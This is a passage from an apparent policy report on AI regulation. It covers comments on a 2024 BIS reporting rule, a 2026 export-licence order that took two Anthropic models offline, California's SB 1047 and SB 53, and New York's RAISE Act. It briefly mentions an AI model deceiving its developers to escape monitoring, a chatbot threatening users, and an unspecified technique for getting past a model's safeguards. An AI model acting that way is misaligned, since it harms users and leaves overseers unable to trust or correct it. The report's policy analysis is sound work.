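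BIS could have accepted all of this without losing any information. OpenAI made a more restrictive request. According to Bullock, the company wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI". The limit on use might have prevented officials from acting on anything they learned that fell outside that purpose.

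### What the comment letters asked for

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the collection of data on the AI industry but criticised the use of computing power to decide who must report. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, wanted BIS to hear from more people and learn of sudden breakthroughs sooner.

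| Commenter | Disputed BIS's authority? | Frequency of reports | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No | Once a year | Clearer instructions; exemption from public-records requests |
| CCIA | No | Once or twice a year | 60 days to answer follow-up questions; secure submission; exemption from public-records requests |
| SIIA | No | Once or twice a year | Fewer data points; secure submission; alignment with foreign rules |
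| Center for Data Innovation | No | No change requested | Thresholds based on performance; adjustments for open-source models |
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Yes | None: withdraw the rule | None |
| IAPS | No | Quarterly, plus extra reports when needed | A voluntary channel for staff and outsiders; sharing of safety information with other bodies |

Only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS to withdraw the rule. The three trade groups asked for less frequent reports. IAPS asked for more reporting, as did the Future of Life Institute, whose *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for company workers and a registry of chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* praised the reporting process as well designed.

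The developers' own letters were closer to those of the trade groups. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and better security. He found that none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle, which he thought unsurprising because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Companies may be more polite in public letters than in private conversations with officials.

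Of the requested reductions in reporting, annual reports would have weakened the rule more than twice-yearly ones. Each notification was to cover plans for the following six months, so two a year would still have covered every month in advance. One a year would have left six months uncovered, long enough for a company to plan and finish a training run before BIS heard about it. Even twice-yearly reports would miss plans that a company made just after filing, the kind of gap that worried IAPS.

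The Center for Data Innovation's alternative had a similar drawback. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows before training begins how much a model will need, and can measure the model's performance only afterwards. A rule based on performance alone would have deprived BIS of most of the advance notice it wanted.

### If Congress had passed the same text

One way to sort these objections is to ask whether the critics would still have had a complaint if Congress had enacted the BIS rule word for word.

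The three objections about authority would mostly disappear if Congress passed the reporting requirement as a law. Congress can require reports from companies that have no defence contracts, it does not need an emergency to pass an ordinary law, and the law itself would show that Congress had approved the requirement. Some constitutional arguments would remain, because the Constitution also limits Congress. The 20 attorneys general, for example, had asked for protection against government censorship.

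Nearly all the objections in the trade groups' letters are substantive and would still apply if a statute imposed the same requirements. They include complaints about confidentiality, quarterly deadlines, hours of work, compute thresholds and open-source developers. Confidentiality counts as substantive, though it sounds procedural, because an insecure inbox would be just as insecure under a statute.

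The Americans for Prosperity Foundation disputed the government's authority and also warned that reporting would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk. A statute would not have resolved those last two concerns. Schmidt and Kimbrell wrote that Congress should legislate if oversight on this scale was warranted, but they did not say it was, so resolving the dispute over authority would probably not have won their support.

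### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked the executive order within days of taking office, and by 24 January 2025 DLA Piper (2025) was advising clients that he also intended to review all of the Biden administration's guidance on AI. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, as the Trump administration did.

No final rule or formal notice withdrawing the proposed rule has come to light. The *Regulatory Reform Report* from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs lists regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal 2025. Its Commerce Department section includes a BIS change to firearms licences but not the AI rule. BIS most likely let the proposal lapse after the order that prompted it was revoked, but the rule's absence from one list does not prove that.

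Revoking the order did not change section 705, so a later president could demand similar reports, provided Congress keeps the DPA in force. When Schmidt and Kimbrell wrote, the DPA was due to expire in 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

The industry ended up with a lighter burden than its trade groups had requested in their letters, but the letters are poor evidence of regulatory capture. The companies had asked BIS to change the rule, and the new president, Trump, removed its basis. Showing that companies brought about the revocation would require evidence of what they asked Trump or his advisers to do.

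### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Seventeen months later, the same department gave critics of executive power a much stronger case. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

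Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company would now need a licence to export or transfer them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

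The two sides disagreed about the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique for getting around Fable's safeguards and said it had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

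The legal basis was also uncertain, though Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible. Export law covers intangible technology, and BIS can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a customer who uses Fable online never receives the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so it is doubtful that this use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

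The two provisions Lutnick cited do not settle the doubt. One concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out, he restricted access for all foreign nationals. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, seems a better fit.

This action was worse than Biden's rule by every procedural standard that critics had applied to that rule. BIS had published its 2024 proposal, applied it to every company above a threshold and given the public a month to comment. Lutnick's letter went privately to one company, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global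 (2026). The consequences were also far heavier, since Biden's rule would have taken a company some staff time, whereas Anthropic lost the use of two products, one of which it had released widely only that week.

The R Street Institute objected, in nearly the same terms as the critics of 2023 and 2024, that the government was stretching its authority. It argued that treating a general commercial service like a weapon took the law far beyond its scope, and that any later administration could now do the same to a company it disliked. Rozenshtein was more willing to accept the legal basis, but he also concluded that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

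Anthropic's objection was narrower. It complied with what it called a legal directive and did not accuse the government of exceeding its powers. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this action had not followed such a process. In 2024, when BIS was asking only for reports, Anthropic had suggested only adjustments to a rule that rested on executive authority. The change may reflect principle, since shutting down a product demands better safeguards than requesting information does, but it is also what one would expect of a company protecting its business. Anthropic also disputed the facts, so a statute would have met only part of its complaint.

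Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it. Neither objected to how the Commerce Department had used its authority. The administration itself was the most clearly inconsistent. It revoked Biden's reporting requirement, then disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days after that imposed a licence on one company.

The organisations that fought over the 2024 rule are harder to judge. The Chamber, CCIA, SIIA and the Center for Data Innovation had not disputed BIS's authority then, so they had no principle on that point to apply in 2026. Chilson and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had disputed it, arguing that Congress should decide and that a defence law should not become a general power over AI. Those arguments apply at least as well to Lutnick's letter. The fairest test of their consistency is whether they would press the same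 arguments against a Republican administration, which cannot be known from what they wrote in 2024.

On one point, they could accept the letter without contradicting themselves. Biden's officials never named an emergency, while Trump's said they were responding to a specific and urgent danger. Someone who believed Sacks's account could reasonably treat the two cases differently. Tech Policy Press reported that about two weeks later, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, which weakened that defence. The government had not explained why those employees had needed a licence in mid-June if they could safely use the model without one at the end of the month.

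## Substantive objections: California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Opponents had far more to object to in SB 1047 than in the federal reporting rule that followed in September, which would only have collected information. The bill would also have required developers to take precautions and let the state sue those who did not.

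### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

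Four of its main duties were reporting duties. A developer had to:

- publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts removed, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the audit report;
- send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer, that assessed the harms the model might cause;
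- report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

The remaining duties restricted what developers could do. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. It had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

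The attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation and sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the developer also faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

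### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI methods, supported the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as CalMatters (2024) reported. The largest developers had already promised to test their models, but Wiener did not want to rely on promises because, he said, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it.

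Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. Meta also thought the bill put unrealistic obligations on developers of open models.

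OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on 21 August. In its letter, it argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concerned national security, and it warned that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans but not to anything the plans would contain. The Future of Life Institute lists third-party evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's objections, but the letter contains no objection to either. OpenAI said it supported federal regulation in general, but did not say it would accept the same duties in a federal law.

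### What Anthropic asked for and got

In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It agreed that developers should publish safety plans, but it mainly objected to the state punishing companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months writing a safety plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company wanted the state to check that developers published their plans and told the truth about them. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

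Legislators amended the bill in August and accepted some of these requests.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed |
| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Added |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders for any violation |
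| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a new nine-member board would approve regulations |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| Remove whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept |

Under the amended bill, a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the state's audit rules and any change to the compute threshold, so Fortune (2024) was only partly right in reporting that the amendments removed a proposed state regulator.

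On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It called the requirement to publish an honest safety plan a major improvement with very little downside. Its remaining worries were mostly about enforcement, including the risk that badly written audit rules would distract auditors from safety.

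The trade associations did not change their position. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other business groups after the amendments, told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

### Compliance costs and start-ups

The California Chamber of Commerce warned of high compliance costs but gave no figure. The best evidence against that warning came from Anthropic, which had applied its own safety plan to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model. But Anthropic stood to lose less than some competitors because it had already paid to develop its plan and they had not.

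Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would also burden start-ups. It pointed out that many of them had raised well over $100 million to train their models. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises that much may spend it on several models or on salaries.

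The firm had a better point about fine-tuning. Before the August amendments, by the firm's account, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models and applied to anyone who modified a covered model. The final bill fixed most of this. A start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model had none of a developer's duties.

Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups, because training runs were growing about fourfold a year and chips were improving. Growth in spending could have brought more companies under the bill. Cheaper chips would have had the opposite effect, since the bill's $100 million minimum training cost rose only with inflation. If the price of computing had halved, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $104 million in 2024 would have cost $52 million and fallen outside the bill.

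### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The letter warned that people who write AI software could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

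The claim came from a clause that required developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury. Perjury means wilfully lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was broadly right about this. It objected more narrowly that company officers would have to swear to uncertain predictions, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause, and might be prosecuted for omitting an unlikely disaster. It argued that officers would protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the reports less useful.

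That was a reasonable criticism of the clause, which legislators removed in August. The final bill provided only for civil lawsuits. The founders' claim was an exaggeration even before the amendments, which left it with no basis.

### Open models

The bill could also have hurt start-ups indirectly, because many build products on open models that larger companies give away. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter that developers would stop releasing such models if they were held liable for how others used them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Mozilla (2024) added that open models make it easier for researchers and regulators to test for risks.

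Some of this criticism concerned the shutdown requirement, which opponents called a kill switch. A developer of an open model cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, but the final text applied the requirement only to models the developer controlled. Lofgren also thought no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off. Customers who use a model on its developer's servers already take that risk, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

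Liability was a more serious problem. The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making an engine's designer automatically liable for any dangerous car later built around it. Liability would not have been automatic, because the bill required reasonable care and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. But developers would have had to plan for people modifying their models, for instance by removing safeguards. The Chamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used.

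NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, published a joint letter urging the state to regulate misuse instead of model development. Andreessen Horowitz noted that making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Those laws punish attackers, but they do not require anyone to make an attack harder. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker can't realistically prevent it. But it argued that an AI model is different because its developer can train it to refuse.

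This reply is persuasive for models that stay on the developer's servers. It is weaker for open models, because users can train away the refusals and the developer cannot take the model back. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against releasing a very capable open model under SB 1047. The bill's supporters could answer that some models are too dangerous to release openly, but they would then be accepting that the bill is partly meant to discourage such releases.

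The reporting duties caused much less difficulty. Any developer can publish a safety plan, and developers had to report incidents involving modified copies of a model only if they controlled those copies.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors could obtain confidential information by filing a public records request. The final bill let developers remove trade secrets from the safety plans and audit reports they published, and the versions they gave the attorney general were exempt from the California Public Records Act. The bill had no explicit exemption for incident reports or compliance statements, which might also have described weaknesses an attacker could use. A further amendment could have exempted these documents too without weakening the reporting duties.

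Another possible objection is that a reporting rule violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to make statements against their will, but this played little part in the main letters. Andreessen Horowitz instead argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce and its terms were too vague. A compelled-speech challenge would probably have been strongest against the duty to assess how much harm a model might cause, which requires judgement, and weakest against the duty to report that an incident had happened.

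### Competition with China

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, where it said the bill would let China take the lead in AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models in a ranking he had helped create were already Chinese.

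Wiener replied that technology companies had also threatened to leave when California passed its privacy law in 2018, but had stayed. More recently, Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules, which supported Lofgren's position. Both examples are relevant, but neither shows how SB 1047's particular duties would have affected Chinese competitors.

The bill never took effect, yet by December 2026 the best open models were Chinese. Stoica may still have been right that the bill would have sped this up, but something else was evidently holding back American developers of open models.

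### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine even though legislators had softened it.

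Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but in his veto message he rejected two of the opponents' arguments (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

He first objected that the bill judged models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". From 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so it could never have extended the bill to a cheap but dangerous model.

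Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute thresholds. They agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models themselves. They add that for a duty such as registering a model, the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument supports compute thresholds for reporting duties better than for bans on release. It also does not address Newsom's worry about small models, though fixing that would have required a broader law than the one he vetoed.

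Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. A rule based on use would have suited harms such as unfair hiring decisions better than it suited SB 1047's purpose, because a model that can help make a weapon can still do so when a company sells it as a writing assistant.

Newsom also wrote in his veto message that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not mention start-ups, open models, trade secrets or China, but that does not show whether they influenced him in private. A sponsor of the bill, quoted by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

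### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Lofgren had made the argument about evidence more fully than Newsom did. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, while discrimination and misinformation were already harming people. She also said the bill required companies to follow official guidance that did not yet exist. The final text only required them to consider such guidance, but a court would still have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, with little except other companies' plans to compare its plan against.

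After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not create new rules until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers similarly called for strong evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

Casper and colleagues think this kind of standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining what went wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents in court. And a good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

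They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it, for example by requiring records and reports. (This is separate from the difference between substantive and procedural objections.) A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because the reports supply the missing evidence.

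Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. SB 1047 contained versions of at least seven, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and a provision letting courts compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors.

The argument convincingly defends those parts of the bill. It is a much weaker defence of the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which limited what developers could do. Lofgren and Newsom could have accepted the whole argument and still opposed SB 1047, but they would have struggled to oppose a bill with only the four reporting duties.

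Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the researchers' article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the researchers wrong. The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can misuse demands for evidence, not that AI companies were doing so. By the mid-1960s researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 the catastrophes that worried Wiener had not happened.

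Opponents of reporting may also fear that it will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but it also helps explain why a company might fight a reporting duty that costs it very little.

### Events since the veto

The objection that evidence was lacking has weakened the most. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose report, as quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, described worrying jumps in capability across several types of threat. The experts relied on what AI companies had reported, which supports the case for reporting duties. In August 2024 Anthropic had predicted that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years. Twenty months later it restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find software vulnerabilities.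 These are still examples of dangerous abilities, not of mass casualties, the harm for which Lofgren had found little evidence.

Fears that the bill would hurt start-ups also look weaker. CSIS could identify only a few models above the compute threshold in 2026, and the revenue test in later state laws would have addressed much of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint.

The criticism of compute thresholds has held up better, since 10^26 operations no longer identifies an exceptional training run.

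The objection about open models remains largely untested, because California did not revive the ban on release. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed the bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53's usual deadline for incident reports is 15 days, as Anthropic had requested in 2024.

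## How company lobbying changed the state reporting laws of 2025 and 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which endorsed no particular legislation but described its approach as "trust but verify". Senator Wiener based SB 53 on the report. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in the same month the report was published, and Illinois followed in 2026.

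The best evidence of how lobbying changed these laws comes from California. Legislative staff there published analyses of SB 53 at two stages, along with letters from supporters and opponents, so readers can compare what companies asked for with what they got.

### SB 53 between July and September 2025

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added most of its reporting duties in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. Its analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes amendments that included yearly outside audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. The committee adopted them despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

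By 5 September, the bill no longer included the audits, and its largest fine was $1 million. The Assembly committee wrote in a second analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill in these and other ways "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the two versions with the written requests of OpenAI and of a trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

| Subject | Committee version, July 2025 | Final version, September 2025 | Written requests |
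|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Same compute threshold, but $500 million in revenue | OpenAI wanted small developers exempted; the coalition opposed a test based on company size |
| Who can change that definition | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department | The coalition wanted to limit the attorney general's power |
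| Published safety plan | Procedures "in specific detail" | The developer's general approach | The coalition wanted less detail |
| Risks from internal use of models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries sent to the state | The coalition wanted to withhold details that might help attackers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No change | The coalition wanted more time for investigations |
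| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | The committee names no company or group |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million | The coalition wanted time to correct errors before any fine |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who handle the most serious risks | The coalition objected to classing contractors as employees |

The definitions provide the clearest evidence of influence. In July the coalition complained that a "catastrophic risk" could arise from a course of conduct, that merely assisting a cyberattack counted as a dangerous capability, and that the bill did not exclude publicly available information. The final version covers only single incidents, no longer counts mere assistance with a cyberattack, and excludes publicly available information. Legislators did not adopt the coalition's suggestion to leave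 out blackmail and theft by deception, which the final bill still covers if a model commits them without meaningful human supervision.

The narrower definition of a reportable incident probably matters more than the smaller fines. Under the July version, a developer would have had to tell the state if someone stole a model's weights, or if a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The final bill requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it does not count reaching a danger threshold as an incident. California will therefore learn of some problems only after they have hurt someone. As one exception, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

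Legislators gave the industry more on whistleblowers than it had requested in its letter. The coalition had said that contractors should not count as employees, but it suggested protecting both under a new term, "covered person". Legislators instead removed contractors altogether, so the law does not protect outside testers who report a danger. Anthropic had asked for that change to SB 1047 in 2024, though it did not repeat the request in its 2025 letter on SB 53. The coalition may have asked for more in private than it did in writing.

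It is also unclear who persuaded legislators to drop the audits, the most important requirement to be removed. A smaller change is equally hard to trace. On 2 September the bill still required operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The legislature's summary of the version dated three days later does not mention this requirement. Cloud companies had an obvious reason to want it removed, but this is inferred from their interests, not from a documented request.

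### Requests that California refused

The coalition argued mainly that SB 53 should apply to models based on how dangerous they are, regardless of the developer's size. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a capable model with fewer resources than its American competitors. The experts' report also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Legislators nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which moved the bill further from what the coalition wanted.

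The higher threshold was therefore closer to OpenAI's request to spare smaller developers, although OpenAI did not propose a figure. It was not a concession to the trade associations that wrote the letter. It most helped companies with large computing budgets and little revenue, such as a start-up that has trained a frontier model but has few customers. Google, Meta and OpenAI were too large to benefit.

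The coalition also did worse on fines than the lower maximum suggests. In July the bill capped the fine for an unknowing, harmless mistake, such as publishing a report late, at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to correct it without a fine. The final bill has no grace period, although the coalition asked in September for at least 60 days. It sets a single limit of $1 million, even for such mistakes, but the fine must reflect the severity of the violation. That limit is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, so it may not deter a developer that finds compliance inconvenient.

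Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a different request in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He proposed that California treat a frontier developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models.

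Lehane argued that national bodies, unlike states, can run tests that require sensitive information and national-security expertise. But the proposed exemption would have been large. OpenAI could have satisfied the proposal with arrangements it had already made, and an agreement to test models for national-security risks need not require a company to publish a safety plan, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers.

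California adopted only a limited version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if it is at least as strict. Signing a European code or a private agreement does not count. This provision is in the bill's September version but not its July one, so OpenAI's letter may have contributed to it, though the timing alone does not prove that.

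The industry partly shaped SB 53. Official documents rarely say that legislators narrowed a bill to satisfy its opponents, and several changes closely match what the coalition had requested. But Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, so he might have dropped some provisions without any lobbying. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29–8, so the concessions did not win over everyone.

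*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. That argument supports the decision not to prescribe technical standards, but not the removal of the audits, which would only have checked whether developers followed their own plans and whether those plans were clear enough to judge compliance.

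### Why Anthropic supported the bill and trade associations did not

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer to register a position with the committee. In its letter of support, it said it backed SB 53, after hesitating over SB 1047, because the new bill required disclosure instead of particular precautions and would make compulsory what Anthropic and several competitors already did. Anthropic preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also feared that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety work and publish less about it.

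These reasons are consistent with both what Anthropic had asked for in 2024 and self-interest. A company that already publishes its plans loses little when the law requires it to, and gains if competitors must do the same. Critics later accused Anthropic of using such rules to hold back competitors. But the company praised the exemption for smaller firms, which spares many of the start-ups it was supposedly trying to burden.

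The letter describes the bill after the September amendments, so it does not show whether Anthropic would have accepted audits. Anthropic's endorsement of the Illinois law a year later suggests it might have.

Trade associations had to satisfy many members, and an association whose members disagree will find it easier to ask for changes than to endorse a bill. CCIA signed the coalition's September letter, but its members Google and Meta did not register positions of their own with the committee. The July letter acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators not to give some companies an advantage over others.

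The associations also worried about companies that do not train frontier models. They wanted SB 53 to state that a developer was not responsible for a model after someone else had substantially modified it. They opposed whistleblower rules specific to AI because other industries might then face similar rules. Their letter quoted a warning from the experts' report that thresholds based on company size could cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. That risk was small under SB 53, which still applied only to companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

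The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that was not in the July bill. The group may have been working from an earlier version of the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to state regulation of AI development itself. Writing for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should regulate the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. They thought bills such as those in California and New York risked imposing heavy costs on people elsewhere. Changing a deadline or a revenue threshold would therefore not have met the firm's objection.

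### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill was stricter than California's SB 53 when it passed in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment explained in a comparison that July. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators change it. She signed the revised version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

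| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of models | Ban on releases that posed certain risks | Disclosure duties modelled on California's |
| What developers publish | Safety protocols | Safety frameworks with standardised criteria |
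| Incident deadline | 72 hours after learning of an incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| Outside audits | Similar to the later Illinois requirement, according to NYU Stern | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Lower |
| Administration | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office that can make rules |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors, according to the California committee | No equivalent confirmed |

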